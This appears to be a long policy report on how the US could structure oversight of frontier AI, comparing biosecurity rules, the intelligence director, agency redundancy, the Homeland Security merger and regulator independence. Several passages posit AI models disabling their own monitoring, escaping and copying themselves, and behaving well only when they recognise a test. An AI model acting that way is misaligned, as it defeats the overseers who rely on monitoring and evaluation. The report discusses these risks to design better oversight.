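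The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal money for research that is likely to make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways. A single review board will examine proposals that might fall under the ban and can audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists say their work falls outside it. White House staff have the final say over each agency's plan for carrying out the policy. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences money for up to five years.

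A laboratory without federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy. According to a footnote, stopping all such research in the country would take "additional statutory action". The American Society for Microbiology objected to the policy, telling CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safe facilities rather than ban work that helps doctors detect and treat disease. In January, GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) had asked the Health Department to tell the public more about how it assesses such projects.

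Policy on DNA synthesis followed a similar course. Companies make DNA to order, and a customer could try to buy the pieces of a deadly virus. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces federal policy on screening orders from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a condition of research funding under President Biden. The legal basis for that condition was his 2023 executive order on AI. The Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) noted that President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025 and in May gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the screening rules based on it. More than 400 days later, Senator Jon Ossoff was still asking whether new rules existed.

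The new rules arrived on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late, and improve on the old ones in several respects. ARI's *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) criticised the Biden rules for letting suppliers vouch for themselves. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening software and test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, and verify the customer's identity. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must not run any job that verified software has not approved.

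The policy does not take full effect until October 2027 and covers only buyers with federal life sciences funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and that NIST's duties depend on available funds.

| | Select agent programme | Risky-research policy | DNA screening policy |
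| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Statute | Executive order and funding conditions | Executive order and funding conditions |
| Who must comply | Anyone who holds a listed agent | Institutions with federal life sciences money | Buyers with that money, and suppliers that want their business |
| Who checks | Inspectors in two departments | Institutions, funding agencies and a review board | NIST |
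| Main penalties | Fines, prison or loss of registration | Loss of funding | Loss of funding |
| After the change of president in 2025 | Regulations stayed in force | Replaced after 14 months | Replaced after 21 months |

The periods in the last row are not directly comparable, because the research policy is counted from the May 2025 order and the screening rules from January 2025, when the AI order was revoked. The two areas meanwhile went in opposite directions. Research controls became stricter, as the National Institutes of Health told researchers in two notices in May and June 2025 how it would end or suspend dangerous gain-of-function work, but buyers and sellers of DNA were left with rules that the government had promised to replace.

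### What made the difference

The select agent programme has lasted through four changes of president. The July 2026 policy expressly leaves the programme's regulations unchanged, and a White House policy cannot override them because they rest on a statute. A president who wanted to weaken the programme would have to persuade Congress, take the departments through a new rulemaking or cut the inspectors' funding. The last is the easiest, as the cuts at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) show.

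Politics explains part of the contrast. Restrictions on access to anthrax face little opposition, whereas gain-of-function research became a bitter partisan issue after COVID-19, and a statute on it might have faced repeal. But the screening rules had support from both parties and the industry, and they still fell because they depended on an order about something else. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds that companies want Congress to write screening into law. Responsible suppliers lose business to competitors that skip the checks.

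Two bipartisan bills would do this. NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law under which the Commerce Department writes binding rules for every supplier and NIST tests the screening software. The frontier AI bills divide the work in nearly the same way, and they would also rely on Commerce and face the same shortage of testers.

The number of agencies seems to have mattered less than their legal authority. The select agent programme has two regulators and relies on a third agency for background checks, so it doesn't exactly fit either the single-regulator or the lead-agency model. It works as well as it does because the law defines each agency's job. The 2018 steering committee had a clear chairman but no such legal powers. The 1986 biotechnology framework was a White House document, but it lasted because agencies applied it through existing statutes.

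A White House policy on frontier AI would be even weaker than the research policies, because universities depend heavily on federal grants, while frontier developers get most of their money from investors and customers. The government could refuse to buy a company's models, but it could not cut off the company's research budget. A law like the select agent statute would apply to developers directly, and could require them to register their most capable models, admit inspectors and report any escape at once.

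Such a law would be harder to write for AI, since nobody can yet list the dangerous models the way biologists list dangerous germs. But laboratory inspectors check the locks, air filters, inventory and training records, and they can do this without predicting how a virus will evolve. An AI inspector could start the same way, by checking whether a test network is sealed and whether the company can account for every running copy of a model.

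## What the Director of National Intelligence shows about coordinating separate agencies

The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) has much stronger powers than the National Cyber Director, who can only comment on other agencies' budgets, or the 2018 biodefence committee, which had no say over how its members spent their money. The DNI draws up the main intelligence budget, can move some money and staff between agencies, and decides what intelligence they should collect first. Congress created the post in 2004, so there are now two decades of evidence on how much a coordinator gains from having such powers in law.

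### The problem in 2004

Before the reform, the Director of Central Intelligence had three jobs: running the CIA, managing the other intelligence agencies and advising the president, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2024). The director had little control over the other agencies because their staff and budgets belonged to other departments. The NSA and the spy satellite agency were part of the Defense Department, which by the usual estimate controlled about four-fifths of intelligence spending. The FBI was part of the Justice Department.

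The 9/11 Commission found that agencies often did not act on instructions from the Director of Central Intelligence. In December 1998 the director, George Tenet, wrote that the country was at war with Osama bin Laden and that he wanted no people or money spared, but the commission concluded that his memo had little effect on the CIA or on anyone else. The agencies also withheld information from each other. By March 2000 the CIA had learned that one al-Qaeda suspect had a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not put the two men, both later September 11 hijackers, on a watch list until August 2001.

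The commission proposed that one person run the CIA and another "manage the national intelligence program and oversee the agencies that contribute to it" (quoted in Curlee and Feinberg, *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, 2026). It wanted the second person to work in the Executive Office of the President with a staff of several hundred.

Curlee, a former CIA analyst, and Feinberg, a former FBI official, say that false reports of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction also pushed Congress to act. In September 2004 the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs unanimously approved a reform bill, and in December Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act.

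### What Congress gave the director and what it withheld

*Intelligence Issues for Congress* (Best 2010) described the new director's authorities as "substantial", but the U.S. Code attaches a condition to nearly every one.

| Subject | What the director can do | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budget plan | Decide the yearly proposal for the National Intelligence Program | Department heads can attach comments, and the president must approve it |
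| Spending | Tell OMB how to release the programme's money | The money still passes through the departments |
| Moving money | Shift funds to a more urgent intelligence activity | OMB must approve, and large transfers need the department head's consent |
| Moving staff | Send up to 100 people to a new intelligence centre in its first year, and others to another agency for up to two years | OMB must approve |
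| Tasking | Set priorities for collection and settle conflicts between agencies | The president can make exceptions, and the defense secretary can direct collection under agreed plans |
| Failures | Investigate an agency's failure and recommend dismissals | The agency head can refuse, but must give Congress's intelligence committees the reasons |

A transfer counts as large if it brings the year's total from one department to $150 million or to 5 percent of its money in the programme. If the director wanted to move $500 million from the Pentagon's satellites to the CIA, the defense secretary could stop the transfer by withholding consent. The director can block changes more easily than start them, because agencies need the director's approval to move the programme's money and must follow the director's procedures.

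Much of the intelligence budget is outside the national programme. In the 2024 budget year, Congress provided $76.5 billion for national intelligence and $29.8 billion for the Military Intelligence Program. The defense secretary prepares the military intelligence budget, and the DNI only participates in that work. The national programme also pays for the NSA and other agencies whose staff work for the defense secretary.

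The most important limit on the director is a clause that the Pentagon's allies in the House of Representatives demanded as a condition of passing the bill. Section 1018, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Director of National Intelligence*, tells the president to carry out the reform in a way that "respects and does not abrogate" the legal responsibilities of department heads. It does not define "abrogate", so a secretary can raise the clause against almost any unwelcome instruction. In 2008 President George W. Bush ordered agencies to follow the director's instructions, but he let department heads appeal to the NSC or the president if they thought an instruction violated the clause. A serious dispute therefore still goes to the White House, as it would have without a DNI.

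Congress also rejected the commission's advice by keeping the director's post out of the Executive Office of the President. The law bars the director from running the CIA or any other intelligence agency. This freed the director from the CIA's daily work but also took away the staff and operations that had given the old post much of its influence.

### The dispute with the CIA

The first DNI, the diplomat John Negroponte, was a skilled bureaucratic infighter, and Curlee and Feinberg judge his tenure largely successful. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who became DNI in 2009, had a harder time. That May, he claimed the right to choose the DNI's representative in each foreign country. The CIA's station chief had always held that role, but Blair wanted the option of picking someone from another agency where that made sense. Leon Panetta, the CIA director, told his staff to ignore the instruction.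 In November the White House sided with Panetta.

Blair had a reasonable legal argument. By statute, the DNI oversees how the agencies coordinate their relations with foreign intelligence services, under the president's direction. But Panetta had decades of experience in Democratic politics and was close to both the president and the vice president. Curlee and Feinberg report that Blair's predecessors had wanted the same change but did not pursue it because they expected to lose. In their view, the defeat did lasting damage because other agencies had seen the CIA defy the director and win.

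The dispute was over a minor matter, and leaving the station chiefs in charge may well have made sense. It matters here because the DNI should have had more control over the CIA than over any other agency. The CIA's whole budget is in the national programme, and its director does not answer to a cabinet secretary. A coordinator for AI would face the secretaries of Defense and Commerce, who have more standing of their own than a CIA director and whose budgets the coordinator would not control.

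### The missed warnings of December 2009

On December 25, 2009, a young Nigerian named Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner as it approached Detroit. His bomb failed to explode properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him.

In November his father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria that he feared his son had fallen in with extremists in Yemen. The National Counterterrorism Center, which Congress had placed under the DNI, entered the son's name in its database, but no one put him on the no-fly list. Intelligence agencies also had fragmentary reports of a plot by al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen and of a Nigerian working with it. The State Department misspelled his name when it checked its records and at first did not realise that he had a valid visa.

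A White House review in January 2010 found that the failure to detect the attempted Christmas Day airliner bombing in 2009 differed from the failure in 2001. Analysts at the CIA and the counterterrorism centre had access to the relevant reports but did not connect them. The review concluded that the agencies did not need another reorganisation. A harsher Senate Intelligence Committee report in May listed 14 points at which the agencies had failed, and found that none of them saw itself as responsible for tracking every terrorist threat. Dennis Blair, the Director of National Intelligence, resigned the same week.

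By these accounts, the reform had largely dealt with the problem of access, at least in this case, but had not ensured that anyone pursued a warning until it was resolved. The AI incidents that companies are supposed to report to the Super Intelligence Force could meet the same problem. Suppose one company reports that a model disabled its own monitoring, and another reports an intruder it cannot identify. A shared database would let officials see both reports, but someone would still have to be responsible for comparing them, calling the companies and deciding whether the first company's model was the intruder.

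### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the first DNI of President Trump's second term, announced a plan to shrink the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI (2025) promised a reduction of "over 40%" by the end of September and savings of more than $700 million a year. Her office's fact sheet put the cut at nearly 50%, while Defense One (2025) calculated that it was about 35%.

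The lower figure was the most accurate. The exact size of the workforce is secret, so the Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026) gives numbers from congressional aides and from data the administration had shared with Congress.

| Date | Approximate staff | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | 2,000 | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| August 2025 | 1,500 | Defense One |
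| Mid-June 2026 | 1,300 | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Late July 2026 | A little over half the January 2025 figure | The Philadelphia Inquirer |

Gabbard left in June 2026, and Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing finance regulator, acting director. The law requires anyone nominated as DNI to have "extensive national security expertise". Pulte had none, but Trump had not nominated him for the permanent job. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, told Pulte that an acting director should not restructure the office, especially without consulting Congress (Warner and Himes (2026)). On July 28 he still announced a 30 percent staff reduction and said that a fifth round of dismissals was under way (DiMolfetta (2026), *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). If the 30 percent was measured from the 1,300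 people he inherited, about 900 would have remained.

Many of those who left still work for the government, because much of the office's staff is on loan from the CIA and other agencies, and Pulte sent dozens of these people back to their agencies. The government still has their knowledge, but they no longer work together in one office.

Gabbard's plan also folded three specialist centres, for cyber threats, for weapons and biosecurity, and for foreign influence, into other parts of the office. The fact sheet called them redundant because the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for all the agencies, already covered the same subjects. But the office then cut the council too, and about 20 people left or lost their places on it, including senior officers for Russia, China and Europe, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming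 staff as Trump urged* (2026). The office estimated that reducing the three centres would save about $46 million a year, less than 7 percent of the total savings it promised. The cyber centre was especially important because it led intelligence support under PPD-41.

Relations between agencies also got worse. Gabbard set up a task force to root out political bias in intelligence, and it started a turf war with the CIA. The Miami Herald reports that the two stopped working together properly, particularly on analysis. Congress lost confidence too, and according to Curlee and Feinberg, lawmakers let an important surveillance power expire because they did not want Pulte overseeing it. Agencies can therefore lose existing powers when their coordinator is distrusted.

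The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, on the day of Pulte's announcement (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump’s next intelligence director*). Palmer (2026) writes in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* that by late October Clayton had introduced sweeping changes to undo his last two predecessors' work. He was also asking some of the removed staff to return, starting with people who had been on loan, according to an NBC report quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

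### Was the office worth creating?

Defenders of the DNI point to its effect on intelligence analysis. The DNI issued a directive setting common standards for all the agencies, including a shared vocabulary for probability, so that "likely" means the same in a CIA paper as in a military one. The law also requires agencies to record serious disagreements and show them to policymakers. Curlee and Feinberg accept that this made it easier to compare reports that reached different conclusions. But they call the gains modest and note that an American scholar of intelligence had published similar principles in 1949.

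The case for the joint centres is stronger. The counterterrorism centre once had more than 1,000 staff drawn from across the government, and the cuts of June and July 2026 largely spared it. Even an administration that thought the office bloated seems to have found the centre useful, although Politico reported that Pulte had asked for a list of about 300 people there whom he might dismiss. A single budget plan is also useful, because it lets someone see when two agencies are paying for the same thing or when nobody is paying for something important.

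Critics think Congress added a layer of management without giving it the authority to command the agencies. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner warned in 2005 that another level of management would delay and distort information on its way to the president. John Sipher, who spent 28 years in the CIA's operations branch, has argued for dismantling the office, which he says is bloated and has become "another perch from which intelligence can be politicized". Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Intelligence Committee, proposed capping its full-time staff at 650, closer to what the 9/11 Commission had in mind than the 2,000 the office reached.

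Complaints that the office is too weak and that it is too big can both be right. A large staff that cannot settle disputes will still hold meetings, request reports and write policies. Curlee and Feinberg reviewed the office's published directives and found that most were administrative, and many of those simply told agencies to draft their own policies.

None of this evidence measures how much difference the DNI made. The United States has not suffered another attack on the scale of September 11, but better airport security, two wars and luck are also possible reasons. Curlee and Feinberg were openly alarmed by Pulte's appointment when they wrote in July 2026, which may have affected their view of the earlier years. Still, their account fits the disputes of 2009. The DNI did best where agencies could easily accept a common standard or lend people to a joint project, and worst where an agency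 had to give something up.

### What carries over to AI

An AI coordinator could probably repeat the DNI's successes. Agencies do not agree on what counts as loss of control, and a common definition and severity scale would help them as the shared vocabulary helped intelligence reports. A joint centre could build on the TRAINS task force that CAISI chairs. The departments would lose little by agreeing to either the definition or the centre.

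The harder parts of coordination would be even more difficult for AI. Intelligence agencies quarrel over money and access, but they all exist to inform the government about threats, whereas the agencies with a stake in AI have different goals. Commerce promotes American industry, the FTC protects consumers, and the Pentagon wants the best models for its own use. If a developer asked for more time to withdraw a faulty model, these agencies might disagree about whether it should be withdrawn at all.

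The intelligence agencies are also all part of the federal government, so the president can give them orders or replace their leaders. AI developers can refuse such orders, and even a perfect version of the 2004 reform, one that left out Section 1018 and gave the director full control of every agency's budget, would not change that.

AI is an easier case in one respect, because no department has yet built up a frontier AI budget that it would fight to keep. In 2004 Congress was trying to take control of budgets that the Pentagon had held for half a century, whereas CAISI's whole budget is tiny compared with the NSA's. If Congress wrote an AI law soon, it could state who decides when departments disagree, and set a deadline for any appeal to the president, before any secretary had much to defend. The fights over testing in the spring of 2026 suggest that this opportunity will not last.

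### Clayton's powers over AI

Clayton now leads the Super Intelligence Force as well as the intelligence agencies, and some of his legal powers are useful for the Force's work. He can tell the agencies to look for signs that a foreign laboratory has lost control of a model or stolen an American one. The law lets him share intelligence with any person he considers appropriate, so he could warn OpenAI or Google that spies were trying to steal its model weights, once his staff had removed anything that would expose a source. He also sets the rules for access to the most secret information, which could help CAISI's staff get the clearances they need.

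The Director could go further and set up a national intelligence centre for AI. With OMB's approval, he could move up to 100 people into it in the first year, more than three times CAISI's reported staff. But they would have to come from the intelligence agencies, where few people have tested how a frontier model behaves when it acts on its own.

The Director of National Intelligence has a right to see intelligence that federal bodies collect. This would probably include the NSA's results from testing a model, but not a developer's internal records. The Director cannot order wiretaps under the foreign intelligence surveillance law to fill that gap unless another statute or an executive order authorises it.

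Despite these limits, the president can give the DNI other "intelligence-related functions", and the director must then notify the intelligence committees in writing at once. Tracking foreign AI programmes would easily qualify, but it is much more doubtful that pressing Meta to hire an auditor would. Even if it did, assigning that function could not give Clayton power over Meta, because the president has no such power to pass on without a statute.

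The task force's legal strength therefore comes mainly from the other agencies, above all the FTC, whose chairman helps lead it. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reports that the group is focusing on how to use current law to make AI companies behave responsibly, and that Clayton has been mostly well received in Washington. His years enforcing disclosure rules at the Securities and Exchange Commission may help him more with this than anything in the 2004 act, but his successor may not have that experience.

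Since November he has also been acting National Cyber Director, a post inside the Executive Office, even though Congress had excluded the DNI from that office. The 2004 law does not clearly forbid one person from holding both jobs, because the cyber office is not an intelligence agency. But the arrangement again combines coordinating the intelligence agencies with another job, which the reform was meant to end. The 9/11 Commission thought that no recent Director of Central Intelligence had done all three parts of that job well, and that managing the other agencies usually suffered.

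## Whether one responsible body closes gaps or becomes a single point of failure

The weak record of coordinators in cybersecurity and biodefence seems to support making one body responsible. An older argument in public administration opposes this, because if only one body looks for a danger, nobody else is there to catch what it misses.

### The case for overlap

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that public agencies need redundancy. The article opens with an emergency landing. The airliner Landau was on had a rudder problem, and the pilot landed safely by using other parts of the aircraft to compensate. Landau called a commercial airliner "a very redundant system" and thought public agencies should be redundant too. An organisation with no duplication works only if every part works. Acquisition Talk's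 *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), which quotes Landau's article at length, calculates that a process of 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time succeeds only 36.6% of the time.

Overlap can also expose mistakes that a lone organisation would never notice. According to Acquisition Talk, the Pentagon was paying more than $400 million on average for a rocket launch, and learned how high that was only when SpaceX built a rocket that could reach low orbit for under $100 million.

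In *The Architecture of Smart Intelligence* (2006), the law professor Anne Joseph O'Connell applied the idea of redundancy to the intelligence agencies, which Congress had just put under a single director. A dispute from 2002 shows that a second agency can catch an error without changing the government's conclusion. The CIA believed that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The Energy Department's specialists correctly thought the tubes were for rockets, but the government's joint assessment sided with the CIA.

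### When overlap leaves a gap

Several agencies can work on the same subject without any two of them doing the same job. In *Designing Agencies*, Gersen (2011) separates two choices Congress makes when it grants authority: whether to give it to one agency or several, and whether to cover the whole subject or only part of it. Jurisdictions overlap when two agencies can act on the same problem, and Gersen calls it "underlap" when neither can.

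A body that closes gaps can look, from outside, like one that has become a single point of failure. The NSA, Treasury, CISA and CAISI all have some part in testing frontier models, but none can halt a model, and adding a fifth agency with the same limits would not help.

Agencies do not always expand to fill such gaps. Gersen notes that the Environmental Protection Agency insisted it had no power over greenhouse gases, in a case that reached the Supreme Court, and that the Food and Drug Administration denied for many years that it could regulate tobacco. An agency may prefer to avoid a duty that would bring it controversy. Responsibility for loss of control over AI would be unattractive because the agency would get little credit for quiet years and most of the blame for a disaster.

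Sharing a job may make agencies do it worse. In *Too Many Steps of Review?* (Law & Liberty), a former department head recalls documents that still had glaring errors after a long line of reviewers had seen them, because everyone seemed to assume that someone else would read them carefully. Cheng (2005) shows formally in *Redundancy and Reliability* that this kind of free-riding can make a more redundant system less reliable.

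*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) models when a political superior, such as Congress, benefits from giving the same task to more than one agency. Each agency chooses its policy or how hard to work. Extra agencies help when their aims differ from those of Congress. They help less if even one agency wants roughly what Congress wants, and the agencies may then leave so much work to each other that several do worse than one. Congress may also not need a second agency if it can take the task away from the first.

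If Congress wanted strict testing and the Commerce Department cared more about promoting American AI, Ting's result would support having a second tester outside Commerce. The case for a second tester would be weaker if CAISI's leaders already shared Congress's aim. Threatening to take testing away from CAISI would achieve little at present, because no other agency has as many people who test frontier models.

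### The arithmetic of warnings

Suppose one agency misses 20% of warnings. The figure is illustrative, since nobody has measured how often an agency would miss signs of a loss of control.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance that every agency misses the warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agency | 0.2 | 20% |
| Two agencies whose errors are independent | 0.2 × 0.2 | 4% |
| Two agencies that each relax because the other exists, and miss half of all warnings | 0.5 × 0.5 | 25% |
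| Two agencies that read the same company report, which leaves out the problem 15% of the time | 0.15 + (0.85 × 0.06 × 0.06) | About 15% |

Two independent agencies do far better than one, as Landau expected. Two relaxed agencies do worse than one careful agency only if they relax a great deal. If the careful agency misses 20% of warnings, the pair still does better as long as each misses fewer than about 45%, because 0.45 × 0.45 is about 20%. Each could miss twice as many warnings as the careful agency, and the second would still be worth having if it cost nothing.

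Adding agencies helps less when they all rely on the same company report. Each agency on its own still misses about 20 warnings in 100, but in 15 of those cases the company had left the problem out of its report. A second agency reading the same report can catch only the other five, and even with ten more agencies, at least 15 in 100 would still be missed.

Engineers call it a common-mode error when one cause defeats every safeguard at once. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, named it as one of three ways adding guards could make a site less safe. The others were shirking and overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel well protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with more and more guards and found support for two of the three hypotheses, including common-mode error. AI developers might overcompensate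 too, for instance by loosening their own checks because two federal agencies also test their models.

More agencies also produce more false alarms. If two agencies each wrongly flag 10% of harmless models and their errors are independent, 19% of harmless models will draw at least one false alarm. The extra alarms do little harm if they lead only to a closer look, but a lot if an alarm automatically stops a company's work.

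### The arithmetic of decisions

Unlike extra watchers, extra required approvals make the government more likely to act too late. Suppose an order to halt a model needs sign-off from the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and the White House, and each signs on time 90% of the time. If their delays are independent, all three sign on time in about 73% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). With ten required sign-offs, the figure falls to about 35%.

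Shared causes do less damage here than they do for warnings. If all three offices tend to be late on the same occasions, perhaps because they are waiting for the same legal opinion, the chance that all three are on time rises above 73%. It can't exceed 90%, the chance that a single office is on time.

Congress could instead let any one of the three order a halt alone. At least one would then act on time in 99.9% of cases. But if each wrongly halted 5% of harmless models, between them they would halt about 14%.

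Detecting a danger and deciding how to respond may therefore need different structures. Several agencies with different sources of information could watch for danger, and each could raise an alarm without asking the others. One official would then decide whether to halt the model, with a named deputy to act if that official was unavailable. Requiring more approvals would do less harm later, when the government wanted to keep a halt in force for months. The July FRONTIER text partly follows this pattern, since it lets the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders alone but requires the Secretary to renew them.

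The official who decides would still depend on what the agencies report. Gersen warns against confusing centralisation with coordination, because agencies that want a particular outcome may give that official biased information. The resulting decision can be better or worse than the ones the agencies would have made separately. If the NSA and CAISI each reported directly to the Secretary of Commerce, neither could hide a danger by leaving it out of a joint summary.

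### The merger that created Homeland Security

Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, with about 180,000 employees, in November 2002. It combined 22 agencies by the usual count, though Freeman and Rossi put the number above forty. *The Disaster after 9/11* (Perrow 2006) describes three options the government had considered, which resemble the current choices for AI.

President George W. Bush first tried a White House office of about fifty professionals under Tom Ridge, who later became the first secretary of the Department of Homeland Security. Ridge soon complained that he had to clear everything with the White House chief of staff. A commission had proposed a White House coordinator with powers set by law. Congress preferred a full department, and Bush reluctantly agreed.

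Perrow, a sociologist, judged the new Department of Homeland Security a failure, partly because it left out the CIA and the FBI, whose failure to share information had caused wide concern. The department also struggled to recruit the specialists it needed. The administration announced that 795 people from the FBI's cybersecurity office would transfer, but only 22 did. Most of the others preferred to stay at the FBI, which had higher status and more reliable funding.

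The agencies that did move had to fit new duties around their old ones. Around Pittsburgh, security went from 10% to 50% of the Coast Guard's work, which left less time for helping boaters and directing river traffic. Across the whole Coast Guard, the effort to intercept drugs fell by 60% after September 11. The department also inherited 650 separate computer systems. In March 2005, GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2005) still reported significant difficulties in merging the agencies' management systems.

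Perrow thought the improvements in border and airline security could have happened without any reorganisation. That is plausible, but he had no comparison case to test it against. He also wrote about three years after the Department of Homeland Security opened, and by his own account private companies need five to seven years to make a merger work.

Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006), in *Crisis Bureaucracy*, also found that homeland security suffered, but they emphasized funding more. The president gave the agencies new security duties without more money, so they had to take resources from their existing work. They argue that this was partly deliberate, because he wanted to shrink some of that work for reasons unrelated to terrorism. If they are right, some of the damage came from how the president used the merger, and it might have gone better with more funding.

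FEMA's slow response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 is weak evidence either way, because analysts disagree about how far its 2003 merger into the Department of Homeland Security was to blame. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that critics blamed the merger almost directly. The Heritage Foundation compared FEMA's performance before and after the merger and called many of the criticisms unfounded. Perrow thought the merger was one cause, along with inexperienced political appointees and an administration that paid little attention to natural disasters.

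There is some evidence that overlapping oversight can limit political influence. *The Political Economy of FEMA* studied disaster declarations and spending between FEMA's merger into the Department of Homeland Security and Hurricane Katrina. States that were politically important to the president still received more declarations, but states whose members of Congress sat on FEMA's oversight committees no longer received more money. A policy comment from the Mercatus Center attributes the decline in Congress's influence to the extra layers of overlapping oversight that came with the merger. Gersen's theoretical explanation, which cites O'Connell among others, is that an interest group has to spend more to win over several bodies than one.

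FedSmith (2011) reports on interviews with leaders who took part in the post-2001 reorganisations. Eight years on, most still thought it had been right to create the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, but they also described overlapping missions and confused roles. Their complaints are more persuasive than their approval because they had an interest in defending the reforms. These complaints suggest that putting agencies in one department did not end the overlaps between them.

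Congress also kept most of its own committee structure. Before the merger, 88 committees and subcommittees had some authority over counterterrorism, and dozens kept jurisdiction over the new Department of Homeland Security. Perrow quotes Ridge as saying that he and his top assistants testified 160 times in the first year. An AI regulator inside Commerce would probably draw oversight from the commerce, science, homeland security and intelligence committees, all of which would want testimony from the same few experts.

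The merger figure most relevant to the three AI bills is that 22 of 795 people moved. A new regulator built around CAISI could lose most of its expertise if the centre's few testers disliked the move, whatever the law said about transferring the office.

### Which assumptions fit loss of control

The assumption that agencies make independent errors is weak for loss-of-control risks. Few people can judge whether a model is deceiving its overseers, and many of those who can have worked at the same companies or use the same tests. They also rely on developers for logs. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could fool every agency that uses similar tests, even if the agencies work separately.

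A second agency would therefore be most useful if it drew on different evidence. For example, CAISI's testers could study a model and its logs inside the company that built it, while CISA collected reports of unexplained intrusions from other companies. An employee who contacted the government directly would be a third source.

Free-riding is harder to judge because missed warnings usually stay hidden. A year with no known incidents could mean that both agencies worked hard, that neither did, or that no model misbehaved. Auditors could learn more by planting records of known misbehaviour among genuine company reports, then counting how many each agency found and how often both missed the same ones. The results would give Congress a better basis for judging free-riding than an invented figure of 20%.

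The argument against requiring several sign-offs applies better to loss of control, because an escaped model could copy itself within hours, while three departments were still clearing an order to stop it. But a lone decision-maker is a single point of failure, since the Secretary of Commerce might be unreachable or not believe the warning. The July FRONTIER text would make this worse, because no other federal body could step in.

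Congress could give a second official, such as the Secretary of Homeland Security, the power to impose a halt of a few days. If each secretary would act on time in 90% of cases, at least one would do so in 99%. That calculation again assumes their failures are independent, but both would work for the same president, who could tell them to wait.

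## Independence from the president and from AI companies

The Associated Press reported on November 8, 2026, that officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials, who stayed anonymous to protect people still working there. The centre still had no permanent head, and members of Congress had been asking since August why it had stopped publishing its research.

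Critics told the Associated Press that White House staff might change or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in charge of such work. Others thought being closer to President Trump could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

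The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI, and instead issued a statement about the Super Intelligence Force and the risk report that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers. In October, an official had blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the plan to move the centre's leaders. According to a Commerce official cited by Reuters, Secretary Howard Lutnick had himself invited Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier.

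Neither story contains evidence that anyone altered a test result. But outsiders cannot check because the centre publishes nothing. The Associated Press contrasted this with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles into walls and publish the data.

People who want CAISI protected from politics are mostly thinking about factual findings, such as whether a model deceives its overseers, because the facts are the same whichever party is in power. People who want the president in control are mostly thinking about decisions, such as whether to order a halt to a model. Such an order could make an American company lose its lead over a Chinese rival or take a tool away from the military, so they want someone voters can punish to make that choice. The law now favours presidential control over decisions but leaves Congress some room to protect findings.

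### The end of the independent commission

When Congress wanted to keep a regulator at a distance from the president, it usually created an independent commission. The FTC has five commissioners, no more than three of whom may belong to the same party. They serve seven-year terms, and under the statute the president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The dismissal rule mattered most, because without it the president could end a commissioner's term at any time. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, reasoning that the FTC's work was not really executive because it was partly legislative and partly judicial.

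Even then, commissions were only partly independent. Lawfare notes that the president still appointed the commissioners and chose the chair, Congress kept its oversight powers, and courts could review the FTC's actions.

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He said only that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026.

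Chief Justice John Roberts based his reasoning on the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president and makes that president responsible for carrying out the laws. Presidents need subordinates to do this, and Roberts reasoned that they can answer for their subordinates' work only if they can dismiss those they do not trust. He argued that the first Congress had accepted this in 1789. He then found that the FTC does executive work because it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings and sues in federal court. The Court overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision.

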